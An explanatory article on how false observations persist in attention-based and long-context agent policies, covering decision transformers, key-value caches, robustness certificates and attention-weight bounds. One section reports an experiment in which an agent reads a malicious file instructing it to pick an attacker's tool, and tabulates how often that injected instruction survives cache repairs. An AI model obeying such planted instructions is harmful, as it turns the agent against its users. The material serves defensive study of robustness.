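# How corrupted observations persist in attention-based and long-context policies

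## Policies that read a window of past observations

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes and acts, such as a robot controller, a game player, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Some policies use only the latest observation. Others also use earlier observations, within a span called the context window, because the latest one often omits relevant information. A wrong observation then stays among the policy's inputs until it drops out of the window, and it can affect every decision made in the meantime.

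### The loop and the false reading

A delivery robot in a corridor takes a camera image, its policy picks a movement, and its motors carry it out. The robot is now in a slightly different place, so its next image is different too. This is a closed loop, because the agent's actions change the world and therefore what it observes later. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a state (the robot's actual position and whatever else matters), an action, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step.

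Suppose the camera shows an open doorway where there is a wall, but only at step 40. A hardware fault, random noise, or someone with access to the video feed could cause this. A corrupted observation is any observation that differs from what a working sensor or an honest source would have given, whatever the cause.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The agent acts on a false state while the world moves on from the true one. The paper's example is a car that trusts a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. An adversary who could substitute any state might make the problem trivial, so each true state has a set of permitted substitutes, such as every position within the GPS's margin of error. In a toy world with three states,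 the policy that is best under accurate observations earns nothing once the adversary swaps the observed states, and a policy that acts at random does better.

The policies in that analysis use only the current observation. If the robot runs such a policy, the false doorway at step 40 directly affects only one action. At step 41 the camera works again and the policy responds to a wall. Any remaining harm is physical, since the robot may have turned or hit something. A policy with a context window still receives the corrupted image at step 41, along with the new, correct one.

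### Attention

Most policies of this kind are transformers, a neural-network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens, such as word fragments, images or numbers, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Attention is the operation that mixes information between tokens.

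It works in three steps. From each token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices it has learned in training. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token in view and scales the results; these are the scores, and a high score means a close match. It then turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

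weight of item i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all items in view

The weights are positive and sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights.

If three camera frames have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first frame is false, it supplies two thirds of the mix. The formula does not lower an item's weight as the item ages. Order enters only through position codes that the designers add to the tokens, and how the network uses those codes depends on its training.

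Policies that generate actions one after another use a causal mask, which lets each token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. They also stack attention in layers; the original transformer had six, each with eight parallel attention operations. After the first layer, the vectors of tokens that came after the false frame already contain some information from it, and the second layer mixes those vectors again.

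A language model stores the keys and values of past tokens at every layer so that at each step it computes only those of the new token (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026, *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*). This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token and becomes the main use of memory when the model runs at long contexts.

### The decision transformer

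*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the transformer architecture to control. The system learns from recorded trajectories, whatever policy produced them, and acts by predicting the next action from what has happened so far.

The layout has three tokens per time step. The first is the return-to-go, the total reward still to come. In the training data this is a known quantity, since the episode is over. At run time the user sets it, as a request. Then come the state and the action:

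return-to-go 1, state 1, action 1, return-to-go 2, state 2, action 2, and so on

If the user asks the delivery robot for 100 points and the first step earns 2, the next return-to-go token is 98. The system carries out the predicted action, observes the new state and reward, appends the new tokens and predicts again. The published code discards everything before the last K steps, where K is the context length, so the window holds 3K tokens.

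Chen and colleagues used a window of K = 30 for the Atari games Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest, 50 for Pong, 20 for simulated walking and running robots, and 5 for a short reaching task. In the Key-to-Door task, the window covered the whole episode, because the reward at the end depends on a key that the agent must pick up at the start. Longer windows helped on Atari, which is why designers accept them. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) note in *Online Decision Transformer* that the context length can be shorter at deployment than in training, so K is also partly a deployment choice.

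With K = 30, the robot's false image is an input to thirty decisions, from step 40 to step 69. If the robot turned towards the doorway, the window also contains that action and the accurate images that followed from it. Unlike the false image, a misread reward would still affect the policy's inputs after its step had left the window. Each return-to-go is the previous one minus the latest reward, so a single misread reward shifts every later return-to-go token by the same amount.

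### Language models in the same loop

A language-model agent has the same structure as a robot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything the model can call, such as a search engine, a file reader or a shell. Each call is an action, and the result it returns is an observation.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of policy in the notation of control theory. The agent picks its action from a context that contains all earlier observations and actions, along with the latest observation. Unlike a typical robot, the model can also write a thought, a piece of reasoning that doesn't affect the environment but goes into the context and informs later steps. In the question-answering tests, the observations came from a simple Wikipedia interface, whose search command returned the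 first five sentences of a page.

Suppose the delivery robot runs on such a model, and its vision software wrongly reports in text that there is a doorway on the left. The report goes into the context. The model may then write a thought that the doorway probably leads to the storeroom, so the context now holds both the false claim and an inference from it in the model's own words.

Early evidence from Yao and colleagues suggests that bad observations are hard to recover from. They labelled a sample of 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including a recurring pattern in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. This evidence is weak here because the search results were useless rather than false, and the model, PaLM-540B, dates from 2022.

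A decision transformer with K = 30 reads 90 tokens, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has one of a million. A language model's window is better measured in tokens, written W, than in steps, because one tool result can be a single word or an entire document. The research agent built in *Context engineering* (He, 2026) reads eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. Every document stays in the conversation and takes up context on each later turn unless something removes it.

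Old observations are removed less cleanly from an agent's context than from a decision transformer's. The agent's context can be shortened by clearing or compaction. Clearing replaces old tool results with a placeholder. By default, it starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the latest three results. Compaction starts by default at 150,000 tokens and replaces the conversation with a summary that the model writes. Agents can also keep notes in files outside the window and read them in a later session. After an old observation leaves the window, a paraphrase of it can remain in a summary or return through a note.

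### Recurrent policies

The older way to give an agent memory is a recurrent policy, which summarises the past in a state of fixed size and chooses actions from that state alone. It updates the state at every step: new state = f(old state, new observation). When *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared recurrent policies with transformers, a recurrent network called the LSTM was the usual choice for agents that cannot observe everything at once. A robot with a recurrent policy cannot look back at frame 40. The policy blended the false image into its state at step 40, and whatever remains of the image has passed through every update since. Vaswani and colleagues point out that attention connects any two positions in a constant number of operations, while in a recurrent network the number grows with the distance between them.

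Neither sort of memory is obviously a liability on balance. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their adversarial setting, sometimes no memoryless policy is best in every state. The follow-up work, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), found LSTM policies more robust than memoryless networks under adversarial training. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) explains that an agent that can use past observations may detect and exploit patterns in them. For example, thirty-nine images of blank wall are good evidence against a doorway in the fortieth. The window holds both the false frame and the evidence against it, and the architecture alone does not determine which has more effect on the action.

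### Two kinds of certificate

Testing a policy against attacks shows only whether those attacks succeed. A certificate is a proof that covers every corruption in an allowed set. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of certificate for agents, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still uses these two categories to describe earlier methods.

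A per-step certificate covers one decision. In its simplest form, it gives a radius r such that the policy picks the same action for every change to the observation of size r or less. Wu and colleagues obtain the radius by smoothing, which averages the network's estimate of each action's value over many randomly disturbed copies of the observation. The average has a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much it can magnify a change in its input. If the best action's average is far enough above the runner-up's, no small change can reverse their order. More noise makes the average smoother but also shrinks the gap between the two actions, so an intermediate amount works best.

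A trajectory certificate covers the outcome of a whole episode, usually as a lower bound on the total reward. Wu and colleagues let the adversary perturb the observation at every step, up to a fixed size. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the total perturbation over the episode. The adversary can concentrate it on the steps where it does the most damage and adapt to what has happened so far. Their proof allows for some changed actions, since not every change affects the reward much. In Pong, the paddle's movement matters a great deal as the ball arrives but hardly at all while the ball is moving away. The proof also applies to agents with memory.

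For memoryless policies, per-step certificates can be combined into a trajectory certificate. If the action at step 40 is provably unchanged, the robot reaches the same position at step 41 as it would have without corruption, so the proof for that position applies. However, Kumar and colleagues observe that one step without a guarantee makes the overall certificate vacuous or impractical to compute. Zhang and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that the loss in long-run reward is at most a constant times the largest shift that a permitted corruption can cause in the action probabilities. If the agent discounts future reward by 1% a step, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, but the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when corruption shifts the probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

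When a policy reads a window of past observations, certifying each step separately does not guarantee the whole run. Suppose a proof shows that, if the images from steps 11 to 39 are sound, no permitted corruption of image 40 changes the action at step 40. Image 40 is then corrupted, but the robot still acts correctly, so at step 41 it is in the right position, and its camera is working properly. However, the window now covers steps 12 to 41 and still contains the corrupted image, while the proof for step 41 assumed that the earlier images in the window were sound. That proof therefore does not apply to the action at step 41, and the proofs for later steps do not apply either until image 40 leaves the window.

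One can repair the premise by letting the past images vary too. To cover a single false image, the proof at each step must then allow for it in any of the window's thirty positions. If every image in a window of K images may be off by up to ε, the combined Euclidean error can reach ε√K, or about 5.5ε for K = 30 and 7.1ε for K = 50. A proof that tolerates a fixed combined error therefore tolerates a per-image error smaller by a factor of √K.

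Even this covers only sensor errors. Once an action changes, the robot goes somewhere it would not have gone, and its camera records accurate images of that place. These images can differ by any amount from those of the undisturbed run, and a trajectory certificate has to account for how the policy responds to them.

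## How long a corrupted observation can keep acting

A trajectory certificate has to account for a false image at every step where that image can still affect the agent. The number of steps depends mainly on what the system keeps between decisions. If it keeps only raw observations and actions, the direct effect of the image stops at an exact step, but most systems keep more than that.

### A window rebuilt from raw inputs

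Write x(t) for the raw tokens of step t. A policy with context length K computes

action at step t = f( x(t−K+1), ..., x(t) )

Zheng and colleagues describe the decision transformer as an autoregressive model of order K, meaning that the recent past of a sequence determines its next value.

An observation from step s is an input only to the K decisions from step s to step s+K−1. With K = 20, the setting that Chen and colleagues used for simulated walking robots, a false image from step 40 can directly affect steps 40 to 59. At step 60, if the window contains what it would have contained without the corruption, the action is also exactly the same, however badly the network was trained.

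Even with this cutoff, a small amount of corruption can affect nearly every decision in an episode. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and one observation in 20 is false. A memoryless policy makes 50 of its 1,000 decisions on false input. If the false observations come at regular intervals, every stretch of 20 steps contains one, so a policy with K = 20 reads a false observation at every decision from the first corruption onwards, which is at least 981 of the 1,000.

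The spacing of false observations strongly affects how many decisions are made with at least one in the window. If each observation is false with probability 1/20, independently of the others, a full window of 20 contains at least one false item 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). If all 50 false observations come in one unbroken run, they are in the window for only 69 decisions. An attacker would therefore spread them out, and would need fewer with a longer window. At K = 50, twenty false observations are enough to cover 1,000 steps.

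A policy may still make the right decision when one image in its window is false, because the other 19 are sound. But the per-step certificate assumes that only the newest image can be false, so its guarantee does not apply while an earlier image in the window is corrupted. If the corruptions fall on steps 20, 40, 60 and so on, that assumption fails at 931 of the 1,000 steps.

A corrupted image stops having influence exactly when it leaves the window only if the rest of the window is unaffected and the system stores nothing else. In practice, its influence can last longer through cached states computed while the image was visible, the agent's own actions and text, and changes in the world.

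### Cached states

Rebuilding the whole window at every step repeats a lot of computation. A policy can avoid this by keeping the key-value cache and dropping the oldest entry when the cache is full, which DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, call Rolling-KV inference. The remaining entries are never recomputed. When the robot processed its image from step 45, attention mixed in some information from the false image at step 40. At step 60, the entry for image 40 is gone, but the entry for image 45 still contains that information.

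DeLise and Cromelin derive how far this can go. Let the window hold W tokens, including the current one. In one layer, a token can draw on tokens up to W−1 positions back. The vectors it reads there came from the layer below, where each of them could also draw on tokens W−1 positions further back. If R(l) is the greatest distance after l layers, then

R(0) = 0

R(l+1) = R(l) + (W−1)

R(L) = L(W−1)

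For example, a decision transformer with 3 layers and a window of 20 steps has three tokens per step, so W = 60 and the reach is 3 × 59 = 177 tokens, or 59 steps. The false image from step 40 can therefore affect decisions up to step 99, which is 60 decisions including the one at step 40. If the system rebuilds the window, the image can affect only 20. With a single layer, the number would be the same for both methods, because first-layer keys and values come from the raw tokens alone. Adding layers doesn't extend the effect in a rebuilt window, since no chain of hops can start outside the tokens supplied.

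The same bound appears in reinforcement learning, where designers present it as a benefit. *Memory Gym* (2023), a set of memory tasks for game-playing agents, includes an agent that caches past layer outputs, and gives its maximum context as the number of layers times (window length − 1), plus 1 for the current step. *ReLIC* (2024) uses the simpler product of layers and window, which gives 4 × 256 = 1,024 steps for a simulated robot with 4 layers and 256 cached steps. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) also gives the reach as layers times window. The formulas differ partly because some count positions and others count distances, but the reach itself can also differ. In DeLise and Cromelin's procedure, the cache drops its oldest entry only after the new token has used it, so each hop can cover W tokens. That would make the example's reach 180 tokens, or 60 steps.

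Several common designs have no such limit:

- Some models mix sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, which read the entire history. In *InfiX-V1* (2026) the first layer is of this kind, and another follows every three sliding-window layers, so each sliding-window layer receives vectors that already draw on everything so far.
- Language models put a surprising amount of attention on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, and perform terribly once those tokens leave the window. The usual remedy in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* keeps the first four permanently in view. A corrupted token among those four would never expire. The causal mask keeps later corruption out of them.
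- A cache can also drop entries by importance instead of age. Bai, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *CItruS*, process a long document in chunks and keep the cached states that receive the most attention from the current chunk or from the instruction. Under such a rule, a false item stays for as long as it keeps attracting attention.
- *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) passes special memory tokens from one segment of text to the next, and its effective context does not depend on the network's depth.

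L(W−1) is the farthest distance at which any influence is possible, but the likely reach is much shorter. *LT2* (2026), which studies transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, distinguishes the two distances and estimates the likely one. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so most of a token's vector passes straight through and only a small share comes from attention. If that share is 5%, information that needs two attention hops arrives at 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of its original strength. *LT2* estimates that influence falls to 1% at about 1.5 windows, regardless of depth. In the example, that is about 92 tokens, or 31 steps instead of 59. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* also concludes that the effective reach grows with W rather than with L times W, but *LT2* builds on that argument, so the two sources are not independent.

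The estimate assumes that attention spreads evenly over the window, which is a poor assumption for an item an attacker designed to stand out. Some language models also retrieve facts whose entries have left the cache. For expected harm, 31 steps may be a reasonable guess, but a certificate has to use 59 unless a bound on the attention weights is proven.

### The agent's own outputs

If the system rebuilds the window at every step, no cached state survives, and the robot's action at step 59 is the last one computed directly from the false image. But that action stays in the window as a token, so later actions can depend on it, and further actions can depend on those, with no fixed end.

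In the extreme case, a policy repeats its previous action. If one false image makes the robot turn left, it keeps turning left forever, even though its window holds only the latest step or two. If each action instead carries over 90% of the previous action's deviation, the deviation falls to 12% of its original size after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50, but it never reaches zero.

In general, a policy that reads its own outputs is a process of order K whose state is the whole window. Its next step depends only on the last K steps, but those steps depend on the K before them. A false image therefore stops affecting the policy directly once it leaves the window, but it can still have an indirect effect through the later steps it influenced. This effect can continue until K consecutive steps are identical in runs with and without the image. The windows then match, and the policy behaves the same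 way in both runs from then on.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, work this out for language models that generate text from their own output. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Here the state is the text currently in the window, and each step adds a token and, once the window is full, deletes the oldest. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of W tokens, there are on the order of V^W states. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) uses the same construction and adds that only a small fraction of these sequences are meaningful language.

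Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain eventually forgets its starting text. After n tokens, the probability of any given window differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/W⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/W⌋ is the number of complete windows generated, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to any other in W steps. So forgetting proceeds in units of whole windows, and a longer window slows it down.

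The probabilities of reaching all V^W windows add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/V^W. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of only 20 tokens, ε is therefore at most about 10^−94, and the bound gives no useful limit on persistence in any run that a computer could complete. Real models may forget far sooner, but this theorem does not prove that they do.

The speed also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a string of zeros and ones, with a window of three digits. The model took about 300 steps to reach its long-run behaviour at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached that behaviour after a million steps. If the model always picks its most probable token, two different starting windows can lead it into different loops that it never leaves.

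An agent differs from this chain because it keeps receiving new observations. These can bring the two runs back together. For example, a clear view of a wall may make the robot turn the same way in both. But once the robot is in a different place in each run, new observations can also push the runs further apart.

### The changed world

If a corrupted image makes a robot turn left at step 40, the robot may still be in the wrong corridor at step 60, even though its camera works and its context window holds only accurate images. Erasing the agent's memory would not fix this, and a memoryless policy can have the same problem, because the error persists in the robot's position.

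How long the effect lasts then depends on the environment as well as the policy. A walking robot may regain its balance within a few steps. A robot that drove down a staircase will not return to the corridor, and an agent that deleted a file may have no copy to restore. This time can't be calculated from K alone, so it has to be measured or estimated from a model of the environment.

The context window can make the initial physical disturbance larger. Suppose a false image shifts each action that reads it by 10 centimetres in the same direction. A memoryless policy reads the image once and ends up 10 centimetres off course. With K = 20, twenty actions read it, so without correction the robot ends up two metres off course and may be facing a different door.

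For a decision transformer, the changed world also affects the target return given to the policy. If the detour reduces the robot's reward by 5 points, every later return-to-go token is 5 points higher than it would have been, even after the robot is back on its route. Each of these tokens is correct, but the policy now has a harder target to reach in the time that remains. Notes that an agent saves to files are also part of the changed world.

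### Deleting a bad tool result

The operator of a language-model agent may discover that a tool result was false only after the agent has processed several thousand more tokens. Whether deleting the result from the conversation fixes the problem depends on what the system does with its cache.

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) divides the context into the text before the bad passage, the passage itself, and the text after it. The cached states of the earlier text are still valid because the causal mask kept the passage from affecting them. The states of the later text are contaminated because the network computed them while the passage was visible. A new token can therefore pick up the false information from the passage's own entries or from the later ones, and deleting the passage's entries removes only the first source. The exact remedy is to rerun the model over all the text that follows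 the passage.

To compare the options, Li and colleagues placed two sentences with the same label but different numbers in a long text, then tried to erase the first. The model had to answer with only the second number. With Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing gave the right answer every time, at every length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Deleting the cached entries and shifting the remaining ones into place succeeded 0% to 3% of the time. This high failure rate overstates how often the false number persisted. In parallel tests on Qwen3-8B, deletion often produced the right number along with unrelated ones, which suggests a damaged cache more than a lasting effect of the false number.

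Their tool-selection test is better evidence. An agent running on Qwen3-8B reads a malicious file that tells it to use the wrong tool, and the operator then tries to remove the file's influence. The results, in 100 cases, were:

| Repair | Wrong choices | Of these, the attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file's cached entries | 72 | 53 |
| Delete, and recompute the 15% of the text just after the file | 58 | 44 |
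| Delete, and recompute the last 15% of the text | 45 | 36 |
| Keep everything, and tell the model to ignore the file | 38 | 38 |
| KVEraser | 14 | 14 |

After the instruction's own keys and values were deleted, the agent still followed it in more than half of the cases. Telling the model to disregard the file worked better, but in every failure the agent chose the attacker's tool. KVEraser, Li and colleagues' method, replaces the deleted entries with learned ones that counteract the contamination in the remaining entries. It performed best among the approximate methods. Full recomputation performed better but took 10.7 times as long. KVEraser leaves the later states contaminated, so it provides no guarantee that a certificate could use.

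Commercial services mostly avoid this problem because they reuse cached states only when the text before them is identical. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that changing the system prompt, which comes at the start of a request, forces the service to process the whole request again. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns that clearing old tool results invalidates the cached prefix, and advises developers to clear enough at once to make this worthwhile. The problem can arise in systems that edit the cache in place to avoid reprocessing.

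Recomputing the cache without a corrupted passage removes the passage's direct effect on the cached values, but leaves any text the model wrote in response to it. Li and colleagues' tests had no such text, because the bad passage was followed by background material, documents or an existing task history. An agent's context can include it. If the robot's model read "doorway on the left" and wrote that the doorway probably leads to the storeroom, recomputing without the tool result gives the exact states for a conversation that still contains the storeroom claim.

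Current products handle this leftover reasoning differently. On recent Claude models, clearing a result on the server never invalidates the model's thinking blocks, which store its reasoning from earlier turns, so conclusions drawn from the cleared result can remain. If the developer's program edits an earlier turn, this can invalidate the thinking blocks in every later turn. For accounts created since the end of August 2026, Anthropic rejects a request that includes an invalidated block unless the developer has chosen to drop such blocks. Dropping them removes more of what followed from the false result, though the agent's visible messages and tool calls can still repeat it.

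Completely repairing the context would mean returning to the point just before the false result and discarding everything the agent wrote after it. The commands the agent ran in the meantime would still have taken effect.

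## How much weight attention can give one corrupted item

A false image that stays in the window for twenty decisions may barely affect any of them or may determine them all, depending largely on the share of attention weight it receives at each decision. The number of items in the window and the largest possible difference between their scores set an upper limit on that share.

### The largest possible share

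Suppose the window holds n items and every score lies between −B and B. An item's weight rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise. It is therefore largest when the item scores B and the other n − 1 items all score −B:

largest weight = e^B / (e^B + (n − 1)e^(−B)) = e^(2B) / (e^(2B) + n − 1)

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by e^B gives the second form. Only the gap of 2B matters, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

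| Score limit B | n = 60 | n = 6,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.009 | 0.00005 |
| 6 | 0.9996 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 8 | over 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

A decision transformer with K = 20 has 60 tokens in its window. If its attention scores lie between −B and B, one corrupted token can take almost half the weight when B = 2, and a window a hundred times longer lowers that maximum to under 1%. When B = 6, the longer window hardly lowers the maximum. In a window of n items, one item can hold at least half the weight whenever 2B, the largest possible gap between two scores, is at least ln(n − 1). That threshold is 4.1 for 60 items, 8.7 for 6,000 and 13.8 for a million. If the window is ten times longer, an item needs a gap only about 2.3 larger to get the same weight.

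Long contexts dilute a false item only if attention scores stay within a fixed limit, and designers have good reason to let them grow. A robot that must remember which door it saw an hour ago has to put most of its attention weight on one frame among thousands. If scores had to stay between −2 and 2, with 6,000 items in view, no frame could get more than 0.9% of the weight, including the one that shows the right door.

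The same reasoning gives a minimum weight of 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(2B)), or about 0.0003 for B = 2 and n = 60. A false image therefore gets some weight even when the network has learned to disregard it, although that weight may be too small to change the action.

Dilution also fails when corruption grows along with the window. If a fraction f of the items are false and all of them score B while the rest score −B, their combined weight is

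f·e^(2B) / (f·e^(2B) + 1 − f)

This result does not depend on the window length. With one item in 20 false and B = 2, the false items can hold 74% of the weight. For a language model the items are tokens, so a single false document counts as many false items. A document of 41,000 tokens fills 4.1% of a million-token context and could take up to 70% of the weight at B = 2.

### The dilution argument and its limits

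Hahn (2019) first made the dilution argument in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, while looking for tasks that transformers do badly. One is parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Flipping any single bit reverses the answer. Hahn proved that replacing one symbol in a string of length n changes the transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by n, so the network cannot be confident about parity in long strings.

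The proof applies the weight limit above to each layer in turn. In the first layer, every other position gives the changed symbol a weight of at most about e^(2B)/n, so the vector at that position changes by an amount of order 1/n. In the second layer, each of these positions again gives the changed symbol a weight of order 1/n. It also averages over the other positions, which have each shifted by order 1/n, but an average of shifts is no larger than the largest of them. The total change is therefore still of order 1/n. Each layer increases the constant, but the constant doesn't depend on n.

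Even with scores limited to 2 and only two layers, the constant in Hahn's proof is above 150 million, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for any window in use. Hahn presents the result as asymptotic and notes that a network can do well up to any chosen length if its weights or its number of layers and heads grow with that length.

The theorem also does not cover the last position, whose own vector passes through each layer without averaging. A decision transformer computes its action at the position of the newest state, so the newest observation is not diluted. The false image from step 40 therefore has its full effect at step 40 and shares attention weight with other items only from step 41 onward.

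A diluted signal can still decide an action. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that answers the parity question correctly for strings of any length. With 1,000 tokens, its output score is never more than two millionths from zero, but the sign is always right. Similarly, if a policy picks the highest-scoring action and two actions are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change its choice. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can also enlarge a diluted signal. Chiang and Cholak showed that it could make their network's confidence independent of length if they left out the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. With the constant included, confidence was higher than without layer normalisation but still fell as strings grew.

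Their other task, reporting whether a string starts with a 1, is closer to the robot's problem because the network must retrieve one old item and ignore the rest. In a simple model of what a network might learn, the first symbol's score has to exceed the others by more than ln(n − 1), or the other symbols can together outweigh it. Networks trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000.

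Chiang and Cholak countered dilution by multiplying all scores by ln n. A gap of 1 then gives the chosen item a weight of n/(2n − 1), which is just over half at every length. The change solved the task. It also raised a translation system's BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4 when the system was trained on short sentences and tested on long ones. The same scaling would stop a long context from diluting a false item, so whether a long context protects against one bad observation is partly a design choice.

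Hahn also proves a result that points the opposite way from dilution, for hard attention, an idealisation in which each head reads only its highest-scoring item. For any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the inputs, say 1%, so that in long enough strings the output depends on at most a constant number of the remaining inputs, because the heads attend to the fixed ones instead. Someone who controlled the right 1% of a long window could do this to a policy that used hard attention. The theorem proves only that suitable positions and values exist for each network, and the constant may be large. Still, Hahn cites studies in which trained heads often concentrate on one or a few positions, so the idealisation isn't far-fetched.

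Training pushes real networks towards larger attention weights. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, followed three language models of 774 million parameters through early training. The largest weight from a token to any one item averaged 0.010 at the start and 0.174 later, which rules out treating attention as a near-even average. The training data was ordinary web text with no planted errors, so these figures don't show how much weight a false item would get.

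### How sensitive a whole layer is

The weight limit assumes fixed scores, but changing an observation also changes the scores. To account for this, researchers study the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be of any size.

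The idea of the proof is easiest to see when each item is a single number and the score is the product of the reader's number and the item's. If the reader's number is 0, every score is 0, all items get equal weight, and the output is their plain average. If the reader's number increases slightly, the scores of large positive items rise and those of large negative items fall, so weight moves from the negative items to the positive ones. The output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the items plus 1/n, and the variance has no upper bound.

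For example, suppose the reader's number is 0 and the other two items are 10 and −10. The output is 0. Changing the reader's number to 0.1 moves the output to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the reader's number. If the other items are 100 and −100, changing the reader's number by 0.01 moves the output to about 57.5, or 5,750 times that change.

In this proof, the sensitive item is the query, which for the robot is the newest observation, and the older items stay the same. A slight, accurately observed change in the current view can switch attention from one memory to another. Measuring a false image's weight at one step therefore doesn't give its weight at the next. The image might receive almost no weight for ten steps and then dominate the eleventh, when the robot reaches a place that resembles it.

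Transformers in practice normalise vectors before or after each attention layer, which limits their size and makes the constant finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how it then depends on length. For attention with a causal mask and n vectors of length at most R, the constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n )

Here V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the bars stand for the most a matrix can stretch a vector. With everything else fixed, the bound grows like √n.

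This looks like the opposite of dilution, since a longer window makes the layer more sensitive. The worst case that Castin and colleagues constructed resolves the conflict. They took n − 1 identical vectors and one different vector, arranged so that all the others attend to it, and changed only that one. Each of the other n − 1 outputs then moves by at least the item's weight times the change. The Euclidean norm combines those movements as the square root of the sum of their squares, so for a change of size 1,

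combined movement of the outputs ≥ weight of the item × √(n − 1)

The weight in this formula is again e^(2B) / (e^(2B) + n − 1), with 2B set by R and the matrix A. Dilution determines how far one output moves, and the √n factor accounts for how many outputs move together. With n = 6,000 and B = 6, each output moves by 0.96 and the combined movement is about 75. With B = 2 and the same n, each output moves by 0.009 and the combined movement is 0.7. In this construction, the combined movement for B = 2 peaks at about 3.7 when n is near 56, and dilution reduces it as n grows further.

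In a policy, many of those outputs belong to later time steps. A single decision depends most directly on the output at its own position, so the weight better indicates how much one old item harms one action. The Euclidean constant is closer to a total over all the decisions that use the item.

Castin and colleagues used the weights of pretrained BERT and GPT-2 and the typical size of their vectors to estimate that the gap 2B could reach at least the low hundreds. With a gap of 200, dilution would begin only beyond e^200 items, or about 10^87. This worst case requires vectors that point in exactly the direction a head is most sensitive to. Castin and colleagues placed such vectors directly at the layer's input and did not show that any actual text produces them. An attacker who controls only a camera image or a document has less freedom to choose these vectors.

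Magnification grew more slowly on real text. In tests of BERT and an untrained GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, it grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. A passage 16 times longer therefore doubled the magnification, whereas the worst case would quadruple it. The pretrained GPT-2 was an exception and could exceed √n, because its learned position codes made the sizes of the vectors change with passage length. A hundred tokens is very short by current standards, and the n^(1/4) rate may not hold for contexts thousands of times longer.

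### Tighter bounds

The constants above cover every input of a given size. A local bound covers only small changes around one particular input, and can be much tighter because the attention weights there are known. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives a local bound with two parts, one for the changed content that passes through fixed weights and one for the shift in the weights.

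The second part depends on how strongly softmax responds to a change in scores. This response is at most 1/2, which it reaches when two items share all the weight equally. It is 1/n when all n items share the weight equally, and close to zero when one item holds nearly all of it. Many earlier analyses used 1 as the upper bound, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), confirms the lower figure of 1/2.

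Yudin and colleagues' bound can grow faster with length than Castin and colleagues' bound, but it was much tighter in an image transformer with 196 tokens, tested across 5,000 images. Yudin and colleagues also trained image classifiers to keep the softmax response low. Accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack rose only from 13.1% to 18.9%, so most attacks still succeeded, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

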